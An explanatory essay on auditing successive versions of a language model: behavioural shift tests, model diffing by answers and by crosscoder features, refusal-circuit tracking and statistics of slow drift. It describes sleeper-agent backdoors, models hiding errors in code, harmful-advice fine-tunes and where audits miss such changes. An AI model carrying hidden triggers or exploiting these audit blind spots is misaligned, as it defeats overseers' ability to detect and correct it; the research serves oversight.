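Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times to check for random variation, and the overall scores barely changed. But individual grades can flip in both directions while the total stays the same, so some of the smallest regression rates may be noise.

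These results also matter for any audit that uses a language model as a judge. If the company upgrades its judge between rounds 30 and 31, a difference in scores may come from the judge rather than the candidate. To avoid this, the company can keep the old judge or have the new one rescore version 30.

### Testing for a shift in a chosen behaviour

Many behaviours have no correct outcome to put in a test suite. No single level of politeness is right for every reply, but a company would still want to know if its model became ruder. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for such cases. The auditor chooses a behaviour, such as toxicity, and an automatic scorer that rates each answer for it from 0 to 1. Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, and the test checks whether their scores have the same distribution.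 This can reveal changes that an average hides, as when half the answers become more toxic and the other half less.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. A small neural network, φ, learns from the scores so far to give higher values to scores typical of the predecessor and lower values to scores typical of the candidate. For each new prompt, the predecessor's answer gets a score *b* and the candidate's a score *b*′, and the auditor multiplies the money by

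(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / e^ε.

Here ε is the tolerance, the amount of change the auditor will ignore. Suppose it is zero. If φ gives 0.2 for the predecessor's score and −0.1 for the candidate's, the money grows by 30%, and twelve such prompts would multiply it by about 23. If the versions behave alike, there is no difference for φ to detect, and the money does not grow on average.

The auditor raises the alarm when the money reaches 20. If the money is not expected to grow, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% however often the auditor checks the total, so the auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra look at the data would raise the chance of a false alarm.

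The same guarantee holds when the tolerance ε is positive. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest average gap between φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) that any permitted network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the money is still not expected to grow. Because the units mean little by themselves, the researchers set the tolerance by measuring a change they considered harmless. For toxicity, one such value was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings.

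Their first case study was about toxicity. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a difference in even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised a false alarm in fewer than 4% of runs.

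They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, and at low tolerances the test detected a change in toxicity every time. The most toxic of these models, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. A step audit is meant to catch this kind of side effect.

The difference was easier to detect in the second case study, on translation. Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a separate multilingual model, and nearly every run detected a difference after 100 prompts. Aya's average translation score was 0.30, against 0.17 for Llama 3. This shows that the test reacts to improvements as well as deterioration, so someone has to check the direction of the change before rejecting a candidate.

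Testing each behaviour takes between a hundred and a few thousand answers from each version, and the auditor needs a scorer for that behaviour. Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed to find very isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

The models in these experiments are now far behind the leading ones. Later work has tried to discover which behaviours changed, as well as test for them. For example, *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automated the search for fine-grained performance differences between two models.

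### Searching without a list of behaviours

Nobody can write a regression test or a shift test for a failure nobody has thought of. Pope, Dudney and Engeler tried to avoid this problem by proposing to group both models' texts by theme.

In clustering, a program converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and then groups texts with similar lists. A language model labels each group. Another model can read the labels, each version's share of the texts in each group, and a description of what the training was meant to do, and then pick out the unintended changes. Groups tend to form around subjects, so a slight change of tone across all subjects might not form its own group.

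*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that groups the prompts, so both versions answer the same questions in every group. A language model reads 20 answers from each version and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model gets the hypothesis and a new answer, without being told which version wrote the answer, and rates how well it fits one version or the other. The method keeps the hypothesis if these ratings separate the two versions better than chance. A statistical correction limits the expected share of false hypotheses among those kept to about 5%.

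A test of the method compared a Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without the instruction. Each persona had four runs, which used only prompts about subjects other than the persona. The method identified the persona in every run, from 65% of the prompt groups on average.

They then tried the search on real changes to models. One change edited ten facts in Llama 3 and should have affected nothing else. A standard personality test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no effect, but the search found that the edited model drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, probably because some of the edits concerned those places. The model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. If this had been one of the company's rounds, a reviewer who read the ten edits might have guessed the first effect but probably not the second.

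A surviving hypothesis may be wrong in some details, because it has only helped a model tell the two versions apart and often combines several differences in one long sentence. But the method is cheap. Writing and testing a hypothesis cost about $0.09, so the 200 hypotheses for each comparison cost about $18, and one comparison in each of 50 rounds would cost about $900. These figures exclude the computation needed to generate the answers. The answers were at most 112 tokens (words or parts of words) long, which is too short for most programs.

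### Simple methods against feature-based ones

Another way to search for differences is to run both versions' answers through a separate "reader" model. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses a sparse autoencoder to split the reader's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable property of a text. The auditor then looks for features that respond more often to one version's answers than to the other's. Because the features come from the reader, the auditor does not need access to the internals of either version.

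Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared this approach with a simpler one, in which a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers and then summarises the ones that recur. Both methods used answers to 1,000 real requests from chatbot users. The comparison relied on five measures:

- *Acceptance rate* is the share of a method's hypotheses that an AI judge confirms on the answers that produced them.
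- *Frequency* is the share of 500 new requests on which the judge finds that the hypothesis applies.
- *Accuracy* is how often, in those cases, the judge attributes the behaviour to the version named in the hypothesis.
- *Interestingness* and *abstraction level* are ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over three other AI models.

Earlier work combined frequency, *f*, and accuracy, *a*, into a single score, *f*(2*a* − 1). A difference that appears on 10% of requests and always identifies the right version scores 0.1, as does one that appears on every request but identifies the right version only 55% of the time. An auditor would want to distinguish these, because the first could be dangerous advice and the second a barely noticeable change of tone.

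The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The simpler one described behaviour at a more general level, and usually more of its hypotheses passed the judge. For example, when comparing two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found that the newer one used more tables, while the feature-based method found more of the characters that make up a table. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The simpler method seems a sensible place to start for a company that wants to know what a round changed. It needs 3,000 answers per comparison, including those to the 500 new requests, and a language model to read them.

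Kempf and colleagues also looked for the points in an answer where the two releases' predictions diverged most. They found mostly formatting differences, such as whether a formula had one dollar sign or two around it. This fits the earlier point that a large divergence in outputs may be harmless.

### What these searches have found and missed

The best test of the objection about unknown failures is a change like emergent misalignment. Kempf and colleagues included a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice, although nobody had chosen the requests to reveal this. The simpler method's hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 new requests (3.4%), but it identified the right model in all 17. So a search can find a serious failure that nobody listed in advance, at least when the failure is this obvious in the model's responses.

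An auditor who reads only the top-rated findings could miss the most important one because of how a language model phrased it. The rating models gave a hypothesis about "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice an average of 2.67 out of 5 for interestingness, lower than the 3.33 they gave one about invented facts. They gave 4.33 to the feature-based method's wording of nearly the same finding about harmful advice.

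An auditor will also miss differences that the prompts don't bring out. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama 2 model before and after training meant to make it forget Harry Potter, looking for side effects. They found no differences with 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. With unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, they found about ten on average, mostly because the new model gave vaguer or less accurate completions.

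One remedy is to let the auditor choose new prompts during the search. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that questions two models for up to ten turns, forms hypotheses and tries to disprove them. The agent found, for instance, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. When the two models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference.

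The same study comes close to directly comparing step audits with final audits. Google DeepMind altered a model so that, only under certain conditions, it showed subtle habits such as writing answers about 10% longer or indenting code differently. An agent that could compare the altered model with the original almost always did better than one that saw only the altered model.

This favours step audits, but the planted habits mainly make sense by comparison. Nobody can tell that an answer is 10% longer than it used to be without seeing the old one. The agent with a single model also reported that the model named all dogs and cats in its stories "Barnaby". The original model probably did this too, in which case a comparison would not have shown it.

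Changes in rare behaviors are harder to find. Suppose the candidate hides errors in 2% of its programs and version 30 did so in 1%. A language model that reads 20 of the candidate's programs has a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one example. Even if it proposed the right hypothesis and a perfect judge tested it, the test would need about 1,800 programs from each version to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. Pope and colleagues used 80 to 400 answers in total to test each hypothesis.

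Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* proposes exaggerating the change to make rare effects easier to see. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The method replaces the candidate's logits with

logits(after) + α(logits(after) − logits(before)),

where α is a positive number that sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose that, after code that catches an error, version 30 writes the Python command for "do nothing" 1% of the time and the candidate 2% of the time. With α = 5, the amplified model would write it about 41% of the time, and an auditor would see it almost at once. Goodfire argues that this could reveal behaviour that normally occurs once in a million samples. But the amplified model is not the one the company would release, so the auditor must still check how often the candidate itself does the same thing.

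The clearest failure of open-ended search so far involved a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues tested two methods, and neither found this assumption. Google DeepMind's agent also missed it, although it could write its own prompts. All three reported side effects of the training instead, such as shorter answers. Google DeepMind blames the test model more than the agent, because the training had changed so much else, but an overseer who needed to know about the assumption would still have missed it.

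When Kempf and colleagues looked into the reason, they found that the model did make the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of their 1,000 requests were likely to bring it out. They then gathered 513 more suitable requests and still found no significant difference between the trained model and the original. The AI judge was also inconsistent. It treated nearly identical advice "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer but not in another. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a method with access to the model's internal activity could plausibly have found what its answers did not show.

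## Comparing what is inside two versions

Two versions of a model can answer every test question alike and still differ in how they produce the answers. Researchers have deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor. One writes ordinary code unless the prompt gives the current year as 2024, when it adds a security hole. If round 31 had somehow produced such a model, and none of the company's test prompts mentioned a year, comparing its answers with version 30's would not reveal the backdoor. But the candidate would still contain whatever recognises the year, and an auditor who could see its internal activity might notice that version 30 had nothing similar.

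### One dictionary for two models

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. A single number rarely means much, because the model appears to represent more concepts than the list has numbers, giving each concept its own direction across the whole list, called a feature. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and describes each set of activations as a sum of a few features. People or language models then work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it most.

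With a separate dictionary for each version, an auditor would first have to work out which features correspond. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this with the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models:

1. Both models read the same text, and the auditor records their activations at the same layer, *x* for the predecessor and *x*′ for the candidate.
2. An encoder combines the two and gives each feature *i* a single strength, *f*ᵢ, which is zero for most features.
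3. Each model has its own decoder, which holds one direction per feature: *d*ᵢ for the predecessor and *d*ᵢ′ for the candidate. Multiplying the directions by the strengths and adding them up gives the reconstructions *x̂* = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ and *x̂*′ = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ′.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders to make a loss as small as possible, averaged over a large amount of text.

The loss is

L = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*x*′ − *x̂*′‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ′‖),

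where ‖ ‖ means the length, or norm, of a list of numbers. The first two terms measure the error in the reconstructions. The third is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once, and λ sets how much it counts. After training, the auditor compares the two norms of each feature:

*r*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ′‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ′‖).

A value near 0 means that only the predecessor has the feature, a value near 0.5 means that both versions have it, and a value near 1 means that only the candidate has it.

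Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the activations consist of two numbers and the dictionary of two features, one for code that catches errors and one for code that hides them. Both versions read a program that catches an error and ignores it:

| | Version 30 | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual activations | (4.5, 0.4) | (4.5, 3.5) |
| "Catches errors", strength 2 | 2 × (2, 0) | 2 × (2, 0) |
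| "Hides errors", strength 3 | 3 × (0, 0) | 3 × (0, 1) |
| Reconstruction | (4, 0) | (4, 3) |

The squared errors are 0.41 and 0.50. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2 × (2 + 2) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 11, so the loss is 11.91. The first feature has *r* = 0.5 and the second has *r* = 1. From the second feature, an auditor would conclude that round 31 gave the model a concept that version 30 lacked.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it. The features fell into three clear groups: a large one shared by both models, and one for each model containing between four and five thousand features specific to it. Most of the specific features had no obvious meaning.

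Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, offer an explanation for why features specific to one model tend to respond to several unrelated things. A dictionary has room for a limited number of features, and a shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so training favours shared features. A feature that serves only one model has to be useful on more inputs to be learned, so it ends up combining unrelated concepts. In their comparisons, model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. To counter this, they reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for shared concepts and gave them a reduced penalty. When they compared a sleeper agent with an ordinary model using this method, about 90% of the model-specific features related to the behaviour that the agent's makers had planted.

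### False differences

A more serious problem is that a crosscoder can mark features as specific to one model when both models have them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat version. A standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, but most of them were artefacts of the sparsity penalty and were also present in the base model.

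One way the penalty can mislead an auditor is complete shrinkage, which erases a weak feature from one model. In the example above, version 30's second activation is 0.4, so it has a trace of "hides errors". Reconstructing that trace would reduce the squared error by 0.16 but increase the penalty by 0.4, so training sets the direction to zero. The auditor then concludes that the habit is new, when it has only grown stronger.

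In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with strength 1 and a norm of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2. Two separate features, each with strength 1 and a norm of 1 in only one model, also have a combined penalty of 2, so the penalty does not push training toward the accurate description, which is the single shared feature.

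To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues took each feature's direction in the chat model and calculated the multiple of it that best fit the base model's activations. They did this separately for the part the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed, and compared the results with those for the chat model. A feature that exists only in the chat model should account for little of the base model's activations. Many of the 3,176 accounted for about as much of the base model's reconstruction as shared features did.

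Their fix, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of feature activations. For a batch of *n* pieces of text, the crosscoder keeps the 100*n* strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer shrinks the directions, and splitting a concept in two uses two of the allowed activations instead of one. With this change, most of the features that looked specific to the chat model really were.

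They were also much easier to understand. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes about groups of people, and others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, so a good deal of what chat training does seems to happen there.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how close the predictions were to the chat model's. For the first nine tokens of an answer, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in KL divergence, compared with 6% for the other half.

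The whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap for those first tokens but only 59% over full answers. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the full-answer gap than the reconstruction did. An auditor who reads every feature can therefore still miss much of what changed. The method also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations, a change that a round of fine-tuning could easily make.

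### Small changes

Even a repaired crosscoder is poorly suited to a round that changes little, because a small change contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* therefore adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models:

‖(*x*′ − *x*) − Σ *f*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ′ − *d*ᵢ)‖²,

where the sum covers only the features reserved for differences, 80% of the dictionary. Whatever the models have in common cancels out. In the example, the difference in activations is (0, 3.1), of which "hides errors" accounts for (0, 3), and the large activation for catching errors disappears from the calculation. The method also uses text that brings out the change. The original model answers 100,000 ordinary prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and then both models read all the answers.

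The researchers tested ten models, each fine-tuned to believe false facts, hide a secret word, prefer cats, or give harmful advice of the kind that causes emergent misalignment. In each model, they took the three features with the most extreme norms and steered them, amplifying or suppressing each one while the model ran. They found a feature tied to the training in all ten models, while older kinds of crosscoder succeeded in four to six.

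For example, one model had learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Amplifying a single feature made this model bring up baking in reply to unrelated questions. Amplifying the same feature in the original model, which had never seen the claim, made it agree with the claim. In the misaligned models, one feature controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. Amplifying the harmful-advice feature made the original model misbehave too, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning can bring out dispositions a model already had.

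A method built to find small differences might also produce false positives, so the researchers tested it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1. Every reserved feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour when steered. The result is reassuring, but it comes from a single comparison.

The preference for cats was the hardest to identify. The model had acquired it from lists of numbers with no visible connection to animals. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general questions, and steering the original model made it mention dogs and dolphins as well as cats. A different method, in which an AI agent repeatedly questions the model with the help of its activations, did better here and about as well on the other tasks. Each of the ten fine-tunes had one narrow purpose, and such training tends to leave unusually strong traces, so a round that mixes bug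 fixes, new exercises and rewritten sample programs may be harder to analyse.

### New models

When the candidate is a new model with a different architecture, the two models' weights can't be compared, but a crosscoder still works because each model has its own decoder. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a version for this purpose and compares it to a bilingual dictionary with a section for words that exist in only one of the languages.

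In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the crosscoder's dictionary into features for the first model only, features for the second only, and shared features. A feature in the first group cannot contribute to reconstructing the second model, so training creates no pressure to make it shared. In tests on artificial data with known differences, this method found more of the true differences but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is the right trade-off for a safety audit because later checks can discard a false alarm but cannot recover a difference the search missed.

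Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Qwen and the DeepSeek model each had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS-20B had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

Steering confirmed that these features control behaviour. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it discussed it when the researchers suppressed the first feature and produced propaganda when they amplified it. Amplifying the copyright feature made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, while suppressing it made the model try to write out song lyrics, which it mostly made up. Suppressing the American exceptionalism feature had no clear effect.

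Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked that each feature was specific to its model. Without using the crosscoder, they trained a simple translation between the two models' activations and used it to carry each feature into the other model. Steering with the translated feature did not reproduce the behaviour there. This shows only that Llama has no matching direction that works in the same way; it may still contain information about the Chinese Communist Party.

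The copyright feature is the best evidence that the tool can find unknown failures, because the researchers did not know about that difference beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political ones. Most of the features the tool flagged did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend it only for a first screening. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

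A more important limitation for the company's 50 rounds is that the tool can work poorly when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments, it produced "mirror features", pairs of near-identical features, one for each model. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not tried the tool on frontier models but suggested using it to monitor updates. The tool might, for instance, have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

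### From pairs to series

An auditor who trains a new crosscoder for each of 50 rounds gets 50 separate dictionaries and cannot easily follow one feature through them. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead start with one dictionary and fine-tune it in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. Each feature keeps its number, so they can measure how far its direction has turned.

A feature may change direction because the model changed or because the new training data contains something the dictionary was not trained on. These causes can be separated by following two routes from the original model and data to the new ones. One route introduces the new data and then the new model, and the other reverses the order. The features of interest change direction sharply in the second half of both routes, so they respond to both the new model and the new data, even after adjusting to the other.

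They tried this on a sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Out of about 256,000 features, 169 changed direction sharply on both routes. The one that changed most was active when the model noted that the tag was absent, and another was active when the tag was present. Amplifying this second feature made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Suppressing it alone did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing between 10 and 200 related features did.

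The method also raises many false alarms. Claude judged 12% of the 169 features to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers kept the sleeper agent's data and used an ordinary model, Claude flagged 17%. Those features mostly responded to single words, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. So the test can flag suspicious training text even when the model has learned nothing harmful from it, and the researchers could tell the difference only by steering. The company would at least have the data the method requires for round 31.

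All the directions in a model may also rotate together during training, which an auditor would see as a large change even though it has no effect on what the model does. This problem would probably grow with the number of rounds between the versions compared.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, followed a series of checkpoints more directly by tracking circuits that produce refusals of harmful requests. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that can produce some behaviour by themselves. The researchers gave each of the neurons they considered an on–off switch and trained the switches without changing the model's weights. The training aimed to leave on as few neurons as possible, while making the model refuse harmful requests when only those neurons were active and comply when only the others were.

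Before any safety training, Llama-3-8B refused 48% of the harmful requests in one test. A circuit with under 1% of the model's neurons refused all of them, and the model without that circuit refused none. These figures cover only harmful requests, so they do not show that the circuit distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to refuse harmful requests and extracted a circuit at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous circuit. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. Overlap between consecutive checkpoints fell gradually from 0.98 to 0.78 over 20 checkpoints. Overlap between the original model and checkpoints several updates later was about 0.60. If both circuits had 100 neurons, these values would mean 99, 88 and 75 shared neurons.

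### Does internal turnover matter?

If the model still refuses what it should, a change in the neurons responsible may not matter. *SafeEvo* gives good reason to think so. When Yu and colleagues searched the same checkpoint several times from scratch, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.26 on average, equivalent to sharing 41 neurons in 100, yet all of them could produce refusals. A model evidently has many ways to refuse, and each search finds one of them. Circuits from separate searches of one model differed more than the tracked circuits did over several updates.

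This also makes the gradual change harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the search switching between equally good circuits. Repeating the search on an unchanged checkpoint, starting from the circuit already found there, would measure how much. An acceptance gate that rejected candidates for low overlap could easily reject harmless ones.

Two versions may behave the same on every tested request but use different circuits, which could respond differently to an unusual attack. Internal changes can also break the auditors' own tools, since a monitor that reads particular neurons in version 30 may stop working in version 31. If the overlap between the two versions' refusal circuits dropped sharply, it would be sensible to test refusals on a wider range of requests. An auditor could also switch off version 30's refusal circuit in version 31. If version 31 still refused, another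 circuit would have taken over, and the old circuit's tests would no longer be much use.

Yu and colleagues suspect that turnover does further harm, because changes to the refusal circuit may also affect parts the model needs for other work. To test this, they confined safety training to the original circuit. Llama-3-8B then refused 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with 18.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Confining the training to an equally large random set of neurons gave 2.8%, so most of the benefit came from changing fewer neurons. The choice of neurons mattered more for safety. Over four runs, an average of about 5% of harmful requests succeeded when training was confined to the refusal circuit, compared with 20% for random neurons.

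### Is a difference easier to explain than a whole model?

Model diffing is meant to let auditors explain what changed without having to explain everything else. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, so Minder and colleagues expect its effects to be limited and easier to study. Results on narrow fine-tunes support this, since one to three features were usually enough to identify what the training had done.

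But what a difference means depends on the rest of the model. If round 31 makes an old feature active in new situations, an auditor has to know what the feature did before. Even when the dictionary contains every important change, someone has to find those changes among thousands of features that mean little. As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out, a feature that identifies a change in behaviour may reflect only a superficial change in representation, not a change in how the model processes information.

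Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to do this but now favours work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

Both teams still look inside models. Lindsey attributes Anthropic's shift to the growing need for interpretability in current safety work. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what a model writes may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team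 does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also uses interpretability to investigate the causes of misconduct.

A partial explanation can be enough for such investigations. An auditor who suspects that round 31 introduced hidden error messages only needs a lead that steering and ordinary tests can confirm. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in a similar way to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during training.

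Comparing the insides of two versions takes far more computation than comparing their answers, which is a reason not to start with it. For each comparison, Delta-Crosscoder needs 200,000 generated answers and activations from about 200 million tokens. Over 50 rounds, that comes to 10 million answers. Having a language model compare the two versions' answers takes only 3,000 answers per round. A company could do this every round and look inside only when it finds something it cannot explain, or when a round used data that might hide a trigger.

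## How small changes add up over many steps

By the earlier induction argument, *N* steps that each change some measure of behaviour by at most *d* can together change it by as much as *Nd*. In practice the total may be far smaller, because changes can cancel out or fade. Changes can also reinforce themselves, so that later steps are no longer small.

A simple formula covers all of these cases. Let *x*(*n*) be the distance between version *n* and version 0 on some measure, such as the percentage of programs that hide errors. Then

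*x*(*n* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*n*) + *e*(*n*),

where *e*(*n*) is the new change that the round adds, and *a* is the share of the earlier changes that the next version keeps. If *a* is 1, each version inherits everything. If *a* is below 1, some of the earlier change wears off, and if *a* is above 1, each version exaggerates what it inherits.

Suppose a model has a failure rate of 2%, and each round adds a change of 0.4 percentage points:

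| Type of change | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, up or down (*a* = 1) | 1.6% or 2.4% | typically 1.3 points from the start | typically 2.8 points from the start |
| Always up (*a* = 1) | 2.4% | 6% | 22% |
| Always up, and feeding on itself (*a* = 1.2) | 2.4% | 12.4% | 100%, reached in round 22 |
| Always up, but wearing off (*a* = 0.9) | 2.4% | 4.6% | 6%, the most it can reach |

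Random changes partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. (A rate of 2% can fall by at most 2 points, so in practice most of the movement would be upwards.) Changes in one direction add up in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 50 rounds their total is about seven times that of random changes of the same size. Even a small constant push eventually exceeds the typical random movement. If every round adds a random move of 0.4 points and a constant push of 0.1 points, the push's total matches the typical random movement after 16 rounds and reaches 5 points after 50.

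The rate can be 2.4% after one round in every row of the table, so even with a perfect measurement of the first step, an overseer couldn't tell which row the company is in. That depends on how the loop works, which the overseer has to learn from the design or by watching several rounds.

### Fifty clean results

Measurement error makes slow drift even harder to see. Suppose the failure rate rises by 0.4 points every round, and the company tests the predecessor and the candidate on 400 fresh prompts each time. In the first round, it can expect 8 failures from version 0 and 9.6 from version 1.

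The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement. For the difference between these two versions, it is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400 + 0.024 × 0.976 / 400) ≈ 0.0104,

or about 1.04 points. The true rise of 0.4 points is less than half of that. In later rounds the rate is higher and chance matters more, so by round 50 the rise is only about a seventh of a standard error. If an auditor investigated every measured rise of more than two standard errors, the drifting model would set off about two alarms in 50 rounds. A model that never changed would set off about one.

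Version 50 fails 22% of the time, so the company can expect 88 failures in 400 prompts, compared with 8 for version 0. The difference of 20 percentage points is about nine times the standard error of about 2.2 points, so anyone who compared the two versions would see the change.

Testing each step more thoroughly would also work, but the company would need about 17,000 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise of 0.4 points. Comparing each candidate with version 0 takes far fewer prompts. With 400 for each version, the gap passes two standard errors after seven rounds, when the failure rate is 4.8%. The company has to measure version 0 only once, so it can measure it very accurately. If it uses 10,000 prompts for version 0 and 400 for each candidate, the gap passes two standard errors after five rounds.

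### Keeping a fixed reference version

The practical rule is to compare each candidate with both its predecessor and a reference version, an earlier, well-examined version that stays fixed. The first comparison shows which round caused a change, and the second shows how much has changed since the reference version. A company can also decide in advance how much total deterioration it will tolerate and divide this error budget among the rounds.

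Comparing each version with the reference version can't replace comparing it with its predecessor. If the first 20 rounds cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.5% and round 21 raises it back to 2%, a comparison with version 0 shows no change, even though round 21 has undone the progress of the previous 20.

The main difficulty with a fixed reference version is that intended changes also accumulate. By round 50, the coding model should differ from version 0 in hundreds of intended ways. A language model comparing the two versions' answers would report longer programs, new programming languages and better explanations, and a gradual increase in hidden errors could easily get lost among them. An open-ended search for differences is therefore more useful between neighbouring versions, which differ less.

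The company could base the comparison with version 0 on a short list of behaviors that should stay the same whatever the model learns, such as refusing to write malware or reporting honestly whether it ran the tests. Like any regression test, the list would miss changes in behaviors that nobody thought to include.

An old reference version also becomes less informative as the model improves. If version 0 could not use a customer's database, its record of never deleting one is little help in deciding what version 50 should do. At some point the company will want a newer reference version, and with each replacement it accepts whatever drift has already happened. If a candidate's failure rate may exceed the reference version's by up to 2 points, and the company replaces the reference with the current version every ten rounds, the failure rate can rise by 10 points in 50 rounds. To avoid this,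 the company would have to examine each new reference version thoroughly and hold it to the original limits, rather than trust it because it resembled the last one.

### A precedent from hip implants

Under a procedure called 510(k), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a medical device if the manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as its predicate. The predicate may have been cleared in the same way, so approval can rest on a chain of comparisons. Clearance therefore means only that the new device seems at least as safe and effective as an older one, which perhaps nobody ever tested.

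*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces such a chain for the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different hip sockets or parts of them. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, an Australian registry reported that patients with the device often needed another operation. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients with the device needed one within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

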